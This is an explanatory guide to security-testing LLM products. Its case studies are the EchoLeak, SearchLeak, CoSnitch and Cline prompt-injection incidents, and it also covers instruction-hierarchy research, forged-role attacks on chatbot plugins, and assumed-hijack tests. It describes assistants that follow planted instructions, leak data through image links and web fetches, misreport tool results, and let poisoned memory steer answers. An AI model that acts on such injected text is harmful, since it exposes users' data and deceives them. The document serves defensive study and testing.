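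Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May, and Gruss thought five months was a long time for such a repair. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said it had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none. Ravia believes that no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

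### What a test of the model alone could have found

Two weaknesses in GPT-4 contributed to EchoLeak. The model followed instructions in an email that it should have treated as information, and it left the email out of its answer because those instructions told it to. A model developer can test for both without Copilot by giving the model an invented email and an invented secret, then counting how often the secret appears where the email's instructions say to put it.

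Even a good test of this kind would have missed the leak, because a web address written by a bare model is only text. Data can leak through it once a product displays the answer in a browser that acts on the address.

The other weaknesses existed only in the product. Copilot's retrieval placed a stranger's email beside internal files. Microsoft's classifier let the email through. Ravia notes that such a classifier needs examples of real attacks for its training, and that these are scarce. The link filter, the browser and the Teams address are ordinary software.

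This makes part of the testing easier because the shop can check its exits without a model. A tester can write an answer by hand, put links, images and fonts into it in every form the web page accepts, and watch which requests leave the browser. Measuring a model's resistance takes many attempts because the model may behave differently each time, but a filter normally treats the same text the same way. The tester can then check whether each approved address lets outsiders publish material or will fetch another address on request. If Microsoft had checked the Teams address this way, it could have found the last gap EchoLeak used without knowing anything about prompt injection.

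Some failures appear only when all the parts run together, such as those that depend on when a filter runs. That timing mattered in the next large Copilot leak.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attacker's text arrived in a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. After one click, Copilot searched the victim's email and put what it found into the address of an image. The researchers demonstrated this with an email's subject line, which can reveal a security code.

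Microsoft's safeguard turned any web code in an answer into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing on the screen. The list of approved addresses should have stopped the request, but it included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search would fetch an outside address. Varonis found that the attack needed all three weaknesses.

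This attack got data out much as EchoLeak did, through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted and that forwarded requests to other servers. Copilot's list of approved addresses, including Bing, had appeared in Ravia's article a year earlier. Closing the Teams route had fixed one address without removing the general weakness.

SearchLeak's entry point was different from EchoLeak's and is harder for a model to resist. In EchoLeak, the attacker's words arrived in an email, so a model that kept track of roles could have ignored them. In SearchLeak, they came from a link, but the product passed them to the model as the user's own request, and only the product had the information needed to tell the difference. A model is supposed to search a mailbox when its user asks, so even a perfect score on a developer's test for indirect prompt injection would not have prevented the attack.

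Microsoft published its notice about SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. It rated the flaw critical, although the score was 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and had recorded no use of it by attackers.

The August leak affected the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another link that needed one click, this time because Copilot would run the request in the link as soon as the page opened. The request could search email, files and calendars that the user had connected, including Google accounts. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. To get data out, the researchers had Copilot fetch and summarise a web page whose address contained the data. Copilot fetched the page itself, so limits on which images the user's browser could load would not have stopped it.

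Varonis also found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, text on the page could add instructions to Copilot's memory. The instructions affected later conversations and remained after the user changed passwords. In one demonstration, they led Copilot to tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk. This attack could do harm without sending any data out, so a team that looked only for Willison's three parts would have missed it.

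Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.8. Microsoft recorded no attacks that used it, and Varonis had seen no sign of any.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text | Email | Link to Microsoft's site | Link to Microsoft's site |
| Private data | Company email, files and chats | Company email, calendar and files | Connected email, files and calendar |
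| Way out | Image, through Teams | Image, through Bing | Copilot's own web fetching |
| What the victim had to do | Use Copilot normally | Click once | Click once |
| Public disclosure | 11 June 2025 | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Harm known to Microsoft | None | None | None |

All three leaks fit Willison's pattern. Aim and Varonis sell protection against such attacks, so they have reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft confirmed and fixed each flaw. It is less certain that there were no victims, because an attack designed to escape the user's notice may also go unreported.

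### Which part of the path to remove

Researchers disagree about where to block these paths. Rehberger argues that Microsoft can realistically control only the exit in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the point where data leaves. An office assistant has to read email and private files to be useful, and no one has a complete fix for prompt injection. Willison has observed that vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the exit.

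Those repairs have a mixed record. In 2023, Rehberger reported that images in Bing Chat could be used to steal data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. But researchers later got data out of other Copilot products through an unusual form of image link, a font and two trusted Microsoft services. Closing exits works best when the product blocks everything by default and its maker allows only what the product needs.

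Gruss places the basic fault earlier, in the mixing of trusted and untrusted material. Reddy and Gujral suggest using internal sources by default and including outside material only when the user asks for it. They argue that this design would have blocked EchoLeak, because Copilot would never have used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. However, Copilot would also sometimes miss a relevant message from a client. In their theoretical comparison of eight defences against six parts of the attack, no defence covers every part, though requiring human approval for the use of outside content comes closest.

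Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where an outsider's text makes a model use data the outsider has no right to see, and hopes that a narrower name will lead to narrower defences. Willison (2025), in a post that shares the title of Ravia's article, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, sees no need for the term because the cause is already familiar, namely that models cannot reliably take account of where text came from. SearchLeak raises a further difficulty for both views because separating trusted from untrusted text helps only if the product labels the text correctly.

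The garden shop has an easier choice than Microsoft. Its customers lose almost nothing if the assistant can't display images from other websites or fetch outside pages, so the shop can block both. It can also have the assistant answer questions about orders in a fresh conversation that contains no reviews. The support inbox is harder to secure, because the assistant has to read strangers' emails and look up orders to reply. That path will still have all three parts after the shop closes the others, so the shop should test it the most.

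## Testing whether the product keeps the model's safeguards working

The support inbox relies partly on the model for protection. The model's developer has trained it to give each message the authority of its role, but the product attaches the role labels. If the garden shop's software labels a review as the shop's own instructions, the training makes the model more likely to follow any instructions an attacker has put in the review.

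### How a model learns whose instructions to follow

Developers call the ranking of roles the instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI has since added a level for the product maker between its own system messages and the user. The garden shop's instructions would be at that level and still outrank the customer's.

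Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of the rule. Start with the set of all possible replies, B₀. Take the roles in order from the highest, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the instructions of role i allow. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the shop forbids discounts and a customer asks for an answer in French. The assistant can follow both instructions, so it answers in French and offers no discount. If a review then contains an instruction to offer half price, the assistant ignores that instruction because it conflicts with the shop's rule.

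The formula applies only when instructions conflict. If a review tells the assistant to mention a rival's spade, that may not contradict anything the shop or the customer has said, so under the formula the assistant would obey it. OpenAI's published rules for its models go further and give tool results no authority by default, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Context Gets Root*. Even then, a model has to work out what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same message can be information in one conversation and a directive in another. For example, a customer's email asking for a refund is information if a member of staff asks the assistant for a summary of the inbox, but closer to a request if she tells it to deal with the inbox.

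Guo and colleagues at OpenAI taught the ranking to GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A second model acted as the attacker, writing a low-ranking message and revising it after each GPT-5-Mini reply until it ran out of attempts. Some tasks were harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not score well by refusing everything. Its average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent.

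Wallace and colleagues found that training early models to follow the ranking worked far better than describing it in a system prompt, though combining the two sometimes worked best. *IHEval* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no noticeable gain from such a prompt. The shop therefore relies on training that it did not do, and that training covers only a few labels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models learn fewer than five levels of authority. The shop may trust its suppliers more than its reviewers, but it has no separate label for each.

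The labels also differ between developers. OpenAI's interfaces return tool results as separate items, while Anthropic's puts them in a marked block inside a user message. If the shop pastes a review into that user message as ordinary text, the review carries the same authority as the customer's own words.

### What 17 chatbot plugins did with the labels

The best evidence on real products comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The researchers examined 17 plugins, ready-made add-ons that put a chatbot on a website and pass its messages to a commercial model. Seven were for WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and ten worked on any site. In a public archive of web pages, the researchers found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including those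 of local governments, universities and airports. Of 200 sites they checked by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that replied.

A product normally sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, took this history from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine, so a visitor could forge the assistant's earlier replies. In seven of the eight, a visitor could also add messages labelled as coming from the system. These flaws gave any visitor the product maker's authority over the model.

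Kaya and colleagues tested this on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked for the system prompt, 1 percent of the chatbots revealed it. With a forged message, 56 percent revealed it under the system label and 55 percent under the assistant label. In all, they got prompts from 219 sites, or 73 percent. They had no copies of the real prompts to check against, so they counted a leak when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot.

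The leaks probably did little harm, since about three quarters of the prompts were close to public templates. The jump from 1 to about 55 percent overstates the label's effect, because the forged messages contained instructions designed to extract the prompt, while the comparison was a plain question. The laboratory tests described below are fairer because they sent the same instructions under each label.

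Outsiders' text could also reach the chatbot through the website's own pages. Fifteen plugins could automatically copy a site's text into the material the chatbot retrieved from, without separating the owner's text from visitors' comments. In a sample of 100 online shops, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. Kaya and colleagues asked the chatbots at those 36 shops about particular complaints, and 13 replied with details from customers' reviews. The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the 13 shops were exposed to an attack but had not necessarily suffered one. Some chatbots refused to discuss customers, so other shops may have been exposed too.

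Most of the 15 plugins then gave the retrieved text more authority than it should have had:

| Label on retrieved text | Number of plugins | Whose authority the text received |
|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | The product maker's |
| Assistant | 4 | The model's own |
| User | 3 | The customer's |
| Tool | 1 | None, as model developers intend |

The researchers read the labels for the WordPress plugins directly from logs. For nearly all the others, they had to ask the chatbot which label the text had. The chatbot's answers were correct where the researchers could check them, but a few entries could still be wrong.

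### How much a false label helps an attacker

To measure the effect, Kaya and colleagues built their own chatbot for a shop that sells water bottles, using 35 real product pages. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, the attacker tried to get the chatbot to write a computer program, as a visitor might do to use the model at the shop's expense. The researchers sent the same instructions as a user message, as a forged assistant reply and as a forged system message, ten times each. They repeated this with system prompts of varying strictness, based on prompts from real sites.

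The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs for the five OpenAI models, the only ones in the test that accepted extra system messages.

| System prompt | Sent as the user | Forged as the assistant | Forged as the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: act as a sales agent | 0 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Strict: refuse unrelated tasks | 0 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Strict, and names programming as forbidden | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

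In the row for the weak prompt, five models had ten runs each, so an average of 9.8 means the attack worked in 49 of 50 runs. It never worked when it was correctly labeled as a user message. The models and the shop's prompt were the same in both cases, so almost all of the difference comes from the label. A developer who tested these models only with correct labels would have missed the weakness that the faulty plugin exposed.

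Stricter prompts helped here, and naming the forbidden task helped most. Even so, the models differed widely. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the program in all ten runs, o4-mini in two, and the other three in none, for an average of 2.4.

In another test, the researchers placed a comment on one of their copied product pages that tried to make the chatbot advertise a rival brand. With the weak prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 advertised the rival in nine of ten runs when the software added the page's text to the system prompt, but in only one when the text arrived as a tool result. The smaller GPT-4o mini never advertised it in either case. Kaya and colleagues think that larger models are better at following whatever appears in their system prompt. If so, a shop whose software adds page text to the system prompt could become more vulnerable by upgrading to a more capable model. Even with a strict prompt and the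 text correctly labeled as a tool result, roughly 5 to 10 percent of attacks still succeeded.

### Why strict prompts did not protect tools

The chatbot also had a tool for posting messages in the company's internal chat. Its instructions were to notify one channel when a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attacker wanted it to post a link of their choosing in a channel that everyone in the company reads.

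The prompts did not reliably protect the OpenAI models against forged system messages. The average number of successful attacks rose from 3.0 with the weak prompt to 4.0 with the strict one and 6.0 with the strictest. This does not prove that strict prompts make tool misuse more likely, because the rise came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which went from at most one success to ten, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from four to none.

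The likely reason is that the strict prompts told the chatbot to refuse tasks outside its role. Writing a program is outside a sales agent's role, but posting a notification is part of this chatbot's job. The harm came from where the notification went and what it contained, which a ban on unrelated tasks does not cover. When Kaya and colleagues had a model rewrite the tool's own instructions to rule out other channels and topics, attack success fell by 40 to 75 percent.

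Newer results also favour specific rules. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security. When a user asked for something the system prompt prohibited, the models followed a ban on all tools 53.2 percent of the time, a ban on one tool 89.5 percent of the time, and limits on how a permitted tool could be used, such as whom it could contact, 91.5 percent of the time. Because the models still sometimes failed, the garden shop should also enforce such limits in ordinary software. If its notification function can post to only one channel, the model cannot use it to post to another, whatever messages it receives.

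Correct message labels protect tools better with some models than with others. In Kaya and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the notification tool when the attack came as a user message, but always did when it came as a forged assistant reply. The three Gemini models misused the tool every time, even when the attack was an ordinary user message. Keeping forged replies out of the conversation history would therefore have stopped this attack on a shop using Sonnet 4, but not on one using Gemini.

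These figures are not reliable estimates of current failure rates. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran each setting only ten times. An attack that works 26 percent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all ten runs. A difference between zero and ten is convincing, but one between two and four may be chance. The attacks were also simple. The researchers wrote five versions for each goal and kept the one that worked best on some of the models, but did not adapt it to each target. In a smaller trial with planted comments, blunter wording sometimes worked about four times as often.

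The makers of the eight plugins heard about the forged histories in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin had moved its conversation history to the server, where visitors could not change it. The second most popular began logging a warning but kept the weakness because some of its features relied on changing messages. Neither maker had dealt with the planted comments when the paper appeared.

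### Whether newer models need the labels less

McCauley and colleagues found that models released since then differ widely. On average, the 32 configurations followed the system prompt over a conflicting user in 84.6 percent of cases, but followed the user over conflicting text in a tool result in only 69.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 never failed the tool tests. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 percent when the user was the attacker, but only 61.2 percent when the conflicting instruction came through a tool.

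One of the simulated products was a shop assistant that read an attacker's instruction in a product description. Across all the tool tests, models resisted instructions to close other people's support tickets 94.0 percent of the time, but resisted instructions to misreport what a tool had returned only 45.4 percent of the time. The garden shop should therefore test whether a review can change what its assistant says about a spade, as well as whether it can trigger an action.

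Warnings in the system prompt now help some models a lot. A detailed warning about instructions in tool results raised average resistance from 63.4 to 76.2 percent. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5 percent. The shop can't know how much the warning will help until it tries it on its own model.

A model can also treat text as a user's message when the product correctly labels it as a tool result. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. With everyday tasks such as managing a calendar, the text passed as a user message more than 95 percent of the time in nearly every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. In a harder test with malicious tasks, Opus 5 carried out 28.6 percent when the user asked for them and 29.7 percent when the request came from a tool result, so the tool label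 gave no protection.

Ye and colleagues had identified a message's wording as a cue to its role, and Edelman and colleagues point to the formatting around the message as another. During ordinary training either cue indicates the right role, but an attacker can imitate both. When the researchers trained a model to resist imitated wording, it remained vulnerable to imitated formatting. Ye and colleagues found that position was also a misleading cue in the open model gpt-oss-20b, affecting a message's apparent role more than its label did. Text near the start looked like system text even without the system label.

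He and colleagues tried similar disguises on coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and none worked. This result is more reassuring, but the tasks were openly destructive, so the models could refuse them without knowing who had asked. Edelman and colleagues also let the attacker insert any characters, some of which a real product might filter out. But when the agents' own software relabelled text from files as user messages, attacks achieved all 13 of their harmful goals in all six coding agents that He and colleagues tested. The labels still matter in newer models, and a product maker can at least make sure that its own software does not mislabel text.

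### How prompts, documents and further training change refusals

A product can label every message correctly and still change how readily the model refuses harmful requests, most commonly through the system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of prompt to find out whether a prompt helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only makes it refuse more of both.

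Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns each share into a position on the normal curve. The researchers calculated two numbers:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is higher when the model separates unsafe from safe requests better
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is lower when the model refuses more readily

System prompts changed c much more than d′. Prompts that stressed refusal gave an average c of 0.302, and prompts that stressed answering gave 0.553. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is typical of the results, moving from the answering prompt to the refusing one would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe requests from about 4 to 7 percent. If the garden shop tests only harmful requests, it will see the improvement but not the additional refusals of safe questions,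 such as those about slug pellets. The evidence is weakest for the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each responded to only about 30 requests per setting.

Retrieved documents can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody has tampered with the documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight models became markedly less safe with the passages. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and the rate was still 7.9 percent when the passages were safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise documents looks different from the requests that models are trained to refuse. Once a model starts answering, it may add harmful details from its own knowledge.

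Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effect of a document's topic from that of its contents. They tested five small open models and found that unsafe answers were most common when a document contained what the question asked for. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4 percent of harmful questions correctly without documents, 41.3 percent with a document that held the answer and 4.3 percent with documents on the same topic that did not. For the garden shop, a manual on pesticides is therefore a bigger concern than a page about spades. Related but harmless documents still made Qwen-2.5-7B, another of the models, less safe, so An and colleagues' finding holds for only some models.

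Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself, by training a finished model on the product maker's own examples, such as old support conversations. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that even harmless, widely used examples could weaken safeguards, though less than harmful ones did. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data had a modest effect on three small open models. But some harmless-looking data weakened refusals strongly, because the models learned to answer requests they had previously refused and carried this over to harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) similarly suggests that the fine-tuned model can still recognise harm but has become more willing to comply.

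A product maker could weaken a model's safeguards by accident, for example by fine-tuning it to stop refusing innocent questions about weedkiller. The developer's refusal scores no longer apply once someone has trained the model further. The maker should therefore give the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after any change to its prompt, documents or training. A hundred harmful questions would probably reveal a change as large as the one in Llama-3-8B, with about nine unsafe answers where there had usually been none. Detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 0.3 to 0.7 percent would take several thousand questions.

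### A checklist for the integration

A tester can't see most of these faults from the chat window, and in many of the plugins the owner's control panel wouldn't have shown them either. None of the eight plugins that accepted forged histories displayed the forged messages in the panel, and only two of the 15 that copied website text showed what the chatbot had retrieved. The tester needs the complete requests that reach the model, from the product's server or the model developer's logs. A shop should ask for this access before it buys a plugin.

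| Question | How to check | The product passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter the conversation history? | Find out where the product keeps it, and try a harmless conversation that the server never recorded | The server rejects the false history |
| Who chooses the labels? | Compare what a visitor sends with what the model receives | Only the server assigns labels, and visitors' messages always arrive as user text |
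| Which role does retrieved text receive? | Put a harmless, recognisable sentence in a test review and find it in the request to the model | The sentence arrives as a tool result |
| Does text gain authority later? | Follow the same sentence into memories, summaries, scheduled tasks and messages to other models | It never becomes a user or system message |
| Whose writing can the assistant retrieve? | Ask about details that appear only in customer reviews | Reviews are absent, or the shop has chosen to include them and marks them as outside text |
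| What can each tool do? | Request recipients and values outside the permitted ones | Ordinary software blocks them even when the model asks |
| Have refusals changed? | Repeat the same harmful and harmless requests after each change | Both error rates stay within limits the shop set beforehand |
| What do the logs record? | Reconstruct a test conversation from the logs alone | They show every message, label, retrieved document and tool call |

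Keeping reviews out can be cheap. Kaya and colleagues built a program that uses a model to find the parts of a page that visitors wrote. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page.

The shop should check the history and the labels before measuring anything else. If either is wrong, a good score on the refusal tests applies only to visitors who don't alter the history, and the shop will have to repeat those tests after fixing the fault.

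## Testing what happens if the model is hijacked

Even when every label is correct, the model behind the garden shop's support inbox will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. The shop needs to know how much damage that could do, even if it's rare. In an assumed-hijack test, the tester takes control of the model's output in a safe copy of the product and tries to do what an attacker would want. The tester then lists everything they could read, change, spend or publish.

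The test needs no attack text, so its result stays valid when someone invents a new kind of prompt injection. It goes out of date only when the product's tools, permissions or surroundings change.

### Running the test

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, defines an agent's blast radius as the harm that remains possible with the product's controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious action it can finish before an independent decision is required. The guide gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself. But it has still read the sensitive records, and the data may leak another way.

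The copy should have the same permissions, network rules and software as the live product. It should also have invented customers, a payment service that moves no money, and fake passwords that the tester will recognise if they leak. For the shop's inbox, the tester can write the model's replies and tool calls by hand. If an agent can run commands on a computer, the tester needs a command line in the same environment, because an attacker's program could do things that the shop's listed tools can't.

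| Goal | What the tester tries in the support inbox | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Other customers' orders, stored files, passwords | How many people the data covers, and how sensitive it is |
| Change | Delivery addresses, order records, saved memories | What remains after the session, and which other programs use it |
| Spend | Repeated refunds, long and costly model calls | The total when a limit stops the tester |
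| Publish | Emails to outsiders, posts on the shop's website | Who receives them, and whether a person sees them first |
| Keep going | Further tool calls after staff shut the agent down | How long its access survives |

The last row is there because, as OpenAI points out, stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. A password or access token may keep working after the agent has stopped.

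Microsoft (2026) describes such a test on Claude Code GitHub Action, Anthropic's integration for running Claude on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub projects use automated jobs, called workflows, to test and publish programs. Microsoft's researchers built a lab workflow whose instructions made Claude give them a command line on the machine. They had an AI model search from there for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They then gave the model the integration's code and directed the search themselves.

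This time they found that the integration removed secrets from the environment in which Claude ran commands, but that Claude's file-reading tool worked outside that environment and could read the workflow's Anthropic key. The researchers wrote a prompt injection only after finding this gap, to confirm that an outsider could exploit it. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic closed it on 5 May. The hour in which the researchers found nothing suggests that a quick test without access to the product's code can miss such gaps.

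### The Cline incident

Cline is a popular open-source coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its maker, also called Cline, added an agent to its GitHub project to sort incoming bug reports. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's integration. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening a report, and that the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, adds in *Clinejection* (2026) that the workflow put the report's title straight into the prompt, so Claude received a stranger's words as part of Cline's own request.

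Cline's bug-sorting agent could read the project's code and edit bug reports, but it couldn't change the code. GitHub lets a project's workflows share a cache, a store of files they reuse to save time. Cline's nightly release workflow used files from that cache and had access to the credentials for publishing new versions. Whoever controlled the agent could therefore tamper with the cache and reach those credentials.

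The credentials used to publish Cline's nightly test versions could also publish its normal versions. On two of the sites that distribute Cline, a credential belongs to the publisher and covers all of the publisher's products. The third site is npm, where programmers get software packages, and Cline used the same package there for both kinds of release.

On 17 February 2026, someone used the npm credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. It stayed online for about eight hours.

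Cline's post-mortem doesn't say when the attacker stole the credentials. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the exploitation eight days after Khan published the flaw on 9 February. But Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of publication, so 17 February must be when the attacker used the stolen credential, not when the theft happened.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the start of the attack to a deleted bug report recovered from an archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened the report on 28 January at 03:51 UTC, and its title contained an instruction for Claude to install the attacker's code. The nightly release ran at about 02:00 UTC, so the theft probably happened no earlier than 29 January. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February. The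 theft therefore most likely happened between 29 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public.

The attacker probably learned of it from Khan's tests. Bargury found that Khan had tried the attack on a public copy of Cline's project, and that the attacker's title closely followed those experiments. Testers who try an attack on a copy of a project should keep that copy private.

Nobody has published a count of the machines the attack affected. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads. This figure is only a rough guide, because one machine can download a package several times, and a company can download it once and copy it to many machines. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations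 that day, which confirms that the package reached real machines but doesn't show how many.

Cline calls the addition benign and says no one took user data. Likhith considers it dangerous because OpenClaw keeps running in the background with broad access to the computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and no one has reported misuse of these installations, but the attacker could have published malware just as easily.

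Khan reported the flaw privately through GitHub and by email on 1 January, 27 days before the hijacking report appeared. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and to the chief executive on 18 January, but neither replied. He emailed again on 7 February and received only a ticket number.

On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passed the warning on. This time Cline replied, saying the next day that it had revoked all the old credentials. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm credential, and the management page they checked did not list the stolen one, which still worked six days after that reply.

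### Who could have found each failure

| Owner | What failed | Could pre-release testing of Claude have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Opus 4.5 followed instructions in a bug report's title | Yes, with invented bug reports |
| Anthropic's integration | Its official example let any GitHub user start an agent | No, but a security test of the integration could have |
| Cline's settings | Strangers could start an agent that could run commands | No, Cline had to check its own settings |
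| The build system | The bug-sorting and release workflows shared a cache | No, but an assumed-hijack test could have |
| Cline's response | Staff missed the reports and left a stolen credential active | No, but a practice incident could have |

Khan writes that Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in the planted title in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that when an automated attacker targeted a different project's Claude-based code reviewer in late February, Claude detected the injection and refused. A more resistant model would have made the attack on Cline less likely to succeed, but an attacker can open bug reports for free and keep trying.

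Anthropic's share of the blame is harder to settle. By default, only people who could already change a project's code could start the integration. In *Security* (2025), its documentation from a month before Cline set up the agent, Anthropic called opening the integration to others "a significant security risk" and advised doing so only with extremely limited permissions. But RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that Anthropic's official example for sorting bug reports did open it to others. Many projects had copied that setting, which made the warning less effective. Cline has not said whether it used the example.

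The default protection also had a flaw. According to the documentation, other GitHub apps could not start the integration, but RyotaK found that they could in one of its two modes. Anthropic fixed this four days after the report. Cline's attacker didn't need the flaw, because Cline had already allowed anyone to start the integration.

Developers and customers can easily disagree over who is responsible for a flaw, as another report shows. The security company Tenable (2026) reported a flaw in the integration in February 2026, and the reporting service first classed it as a configuration issue. After Tenable objected, Anthropic reopened the report, eventually rated the flaw medium severity and fixed it.

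Cline could easily have caught the problem in its own settings. sisaku's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* describes an automatic check that flags workflows which let anyone start an AI agent. The risk from the cache was harder to spot, because the agent's listed permissions looked almost harmless. A tester with a command line in the bug-sorting workflow could have left a harmless marked file in the cache and checked whether the release workflow picked it up. No test of Claude could have revealed this connection between the workflows, because it existed only in Cline's project.

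### Measures that limit the damage

The test shows whether four common protections work. Each makes the product less useful, so the shop should also measure what it loses.

| Measure | What the tester checks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible permissions | Every tool rejects actions outside the task | The agent can't handle unusual requests |
| Isolation | Nothing the agent writes reaches a more trusted program | Slower work, and less sharing of files and memory |
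| Human approval | No serious action happens before a person sees its details | Staff time and delays |
| Restricted network access | Data can go only to approved addresses | The agent can't use most of the web |

Cline's agent had far more tools than it needed. Khan recommended taking away its ability to run commands and edit files. It could still have read and answered reports, but it could not have reproduced bugs. Cline went further and removed the agent. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. Khan expected that change to add a few minutes to each release, which seems well worth it for the added security.

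Forbidding dangerous combinations of tools isn't enough. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such a rule on 1,054 prepared cases, checking whether it would block the attacker's tool given what the agent had already done in the session. The rule blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4 percent of the 510 attempts to do direct harm still succeeded. The attacks that succeeded needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take, so the shop can't block them by separating its tools. It also has to check details such as the size of a refund and the account that receives it.

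Approval works only if the person approving understands the request. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data would go. A message like "Use email tool?" gives staff very little to judge. People who see dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval by default before running unfamiliar commands, but it can run commands without approval inside a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, so isolation can reduce the number of interruptions.

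Testers need to check network limits command by command. RyotaK found that a GitHub command for viewing bug reports also accepted web addresses, so a hijacked agent could use it to send secrets to an outside server. Anthropic added a wrapper that accepts only a report's number and still does everything the agent needs from the command.

These controls can also create a security problem. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct normal work can push people towards tools with less supervision. If approving each reply takes longer than writing one, the shop's staff may start pasting customers' emails into their personal chatbot accounts.

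### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these measures into a simple limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers making changes, so the rule applies even when an attack causes a false refund and sends no data out.

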